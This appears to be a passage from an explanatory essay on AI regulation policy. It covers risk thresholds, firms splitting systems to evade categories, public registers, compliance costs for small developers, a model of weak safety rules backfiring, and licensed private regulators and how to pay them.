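One alternative is *pretraining loss*, which measures how well a model compresses text after the first stage of training. Unlike a count of operations, it should reflect better methods as well as bigger training runs. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that developers adopt common limits based partly on this measure, and commit not to cross each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. But Kaplan notes that pretraining loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to solve science problems and write code.

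No measure of the model can show that a system has moved to a new setting. If 9,000 of the 10,000 systems in the example ran on a few very large models, a computing threshold would flag all 9,000, including every meeting summariser, but it would not flag a small open model that writes a clinic's letters.

### Firms that design around the categories

Companies adapt to what a regulator measures. In *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, Paz (2025) imagines a law that imposes strict duties on high-risk hiring and credit systems. Firms respond by splitting each system into parts, such as a program that filters applications, another that recommends candidates and a person who reviews the result. Each part falls below the legal threshold. Auditors check the parts separately, but the discrimination comes from how they work together.

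Auditing each stage of a process separately can miss a gap that builds up across stages. Suppose a hiring process has three stages, and applicants from one group are 90% as likely as everyone else to pass each one. An auditor who tolerates a gap of up to 20% would approve every stage. But the group's chance of passing all three is only 73% of everyone else's (0.9³), which the same auditor would reject.

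Paz says that this pattern has occurred repeatedly but gives no real cases or data, so how common it is remains unclear. The mechanism is plausible, though, and a voluntary form is especially easy to game. If providers with something to hide word their answers carefully enough that the form flags 50% of risky systems instead of 80%, the regulator catches 20 systems at entry instead of 32.

Paz argues that finer categories can't solve the problem, because it comes from treating risk as a fixed attribute of a system. This goes too far, since a form could record which final decision a program contributes to, and the regulator could then assess all the programs behind that decision together. The Commission's draft guidelines already do something similar for the minor-task exemption. Paz is more convincing in advising regulators to treat their rules as provisional, track the harm itself and revise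 the rules when firms find a way round them.

### What a register can promise

A public register may make people trust systems that nobody has examined. A clinic might see a product's entry and assume a regulator has approved it. Paz warns that paperwork of this kind can create a false sense of control. Each entry should therefore state that registration is not approval and give the date of the last examination, if there has been one.

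The EU's register of exempt systems has not opened, so nobody can yet say how complete it will be. A regulator could estimate this by sampling the market. If testers found 200 products that should be on the register and 120 of them were, the register would be about 60% complete, give or take seven percentage points. In the invented example, if only 60% of risky systems were on the register, the form at entry would catch about 19 of the 100 instead of 32. It could catch even fewer, since providers with something to hide are probably less likely to register.

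Publishing that estimate every year would be a good defence against false reassurance. It would also show whether the register was improving.

### The burden on small developers

In Paz's scenario, small companies that can't afford elaborate compliance leave the market, and the large ones gain. Screening should push out far fewer small companies than full controls would. In the invented example, the provider of a harmless system pays $200 for the form and has a 5% chance of paying $10,000 for an examination. Its expected cost is therefore $700, compared with $50,000 for full controls.

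But the cost would fall unevenly. One firm in 20 would face a $10,000 bill for a system with nothing wrong with it, which could wipe out a small firm's profit for the year. The regulator could pay for the examinations, or at least for those that find no problem.

Exempting small firms altogether would be simpler but riskier. Two people can build a program on someone else's model and sell it to hundreds of clinics, so the number of patients exposed is a better basis for an exemption than the number of employees.

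### When a weak rule lowers safety

A rule can reduce safety even if everyone obeys it. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, show how with a mathematical model of two companies. A developer builds a general-purpose model and brings its safety to a level *x*. A second company adapts it for a particular use and raises the safety to *y*. In their simplest case, the costs and revenue are

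developer's cost = *x*²

adapter's cost = (*y* − *x*)²

shared revenue = *y*

Buyers pay more for safer products, each extra step in safety costs more than the one before, and the adapter can't make the product less safe. Both companies know the rules in advance and obey them if they take part. If they split the revenue equally, the results are:

| | No rule | Minimum of 0.49, for the adapter only | Minimums of 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the adapter |
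|---|---|---|---|
| Safety after the developer's work | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Safety of the finished product | 0.5 | 0.49 | 1 |
| Developer's profit | 0.19 | 0.245 | 0.25 |
| Adapter's profit | 0.19 | 0.005 | 0.25 |

Without a rule, each company contributes 0.25. With a minimum of 0.49 for the adapter alone, the developer can stop spending on safety, because it knows the adapter will have to make up the difference. The adapter does so and earns almost nothing, and the product ends up slightly less safe than without the rule.

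The fall from 0.5 to 0.49 is tiny, but other minimums can cause a larger one. With the same equal split, the equations imply that any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety, and that one just above 0.375 lowers it by about a quarter. Laufer and colleagues prove that every version of this simple model in which the two companies share the revenue has some weak minimum that lowers safety.

Minimums for both companies can make the product safer and both companies richer, because each can rely on the other to do its part. They could not get the same result through an informal promise, since once the developer had done its part, the adapter would earn more by stopping at 0.75 than by going on to 1.

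It is unclear how far this applies to real AI companies. Buyers often can't tell how safe a product is, so they may not pay more for safety. A large developer also sells to thousands of adapters and directly to the public, so it has other reasons to keep its model safe. Screening sets no minimum level of safety, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly.

Screening could still backfire in a similar way if developers assumed that a regulator would question only the firms that use their models. The regulator could prevent this by asking the clinic to report what its system does and the developer to report how the model fails and what has been done about those failures.

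### Who would examine the systems?

In the invented example, the regulator has to examine about 1,000 systems a year. Few public bodies have enough people who understand AI to do this well. Clark and Hadfield (2020), in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, propose licensing private regulators to do much of the work. Clark was still at OpenAI, and Hadfield was at the University of Toronto. Their proposal works as follows:

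1. The government sets the result it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for driverless cars.
2. Private regulators develop ways to achieve it and apply for a licence.
3. Every company in the market must hire one of them, but can choose which and can switch.
4. The government audits the private regulators and can suspend or revoke their licences.

Companies would choose a regulator for its price and efficiency, and the licence is meant to keep every regulator strict enough. A government might then have to oversee five or ten regulators instead of a thousand companies.

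Clark and Hadfield acknowledge that competition would be hard to sustain if only two or three companies made a particular kind of AI. The proposal may therefore suit the developers of thousands of ordinary business systems better than the few developers of the most capable models.

The main danger is that private regulators win customers by being lenient. Credit rating agencies did much the same before the 2008 financial crisis, when the companies that issued bonds paid for the ratings and the US government barely supervised the agencies. Similarly, before the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the US Federal Aviation Administration had let Boeing's own staff do much of the safety certification. An official report in 2015 found that one inspector responsible for overseeing nearly 400 people who did such work for the agency had reviewed the work of only nine in a year.

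A scheme for medical devices looked more promising. Regulators in five countries accept the report from a single audit of a manufacturer by a private auditor, and government inspectors watch some of the audits. Participation grew from 222 manufacturers in January 2017 to 2,711 in August 2018. This suggests that companies liked the scheme, but in 2020 Clark and Hadfield thought it too early to judge how well it worked.

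How the government pays private regulators matters too. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) compares two payment methods in a model where AI companies can see how thorough their regulator is before deciding whether to be careful. Before any government payment, a thorough regulator loses 1 unit and a lazy one breaks even.

Paying regulators a bounty for each unsafe company they catch can fail to make them thorough. If companies behave well whenever their regulator is thorough, a thorough regulator catches nobody, earns no bounty and still has its loss of 1. A lazy regulator also catches nobody but loses nothing, so a regulator does better by being lazy.

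Bova and colleagues recommend paying regulators unless the government finds that they missed something they should have caught. With a payment of 2, a thorough regulator earns 1. A lazy one earns nothing if the government discovers its failure and 2 if it doesn't, so being thorough earns more only if the government discovers more than half of such failures. The government would still need skilled testers of its own, though fewer than if it examined every system itself.
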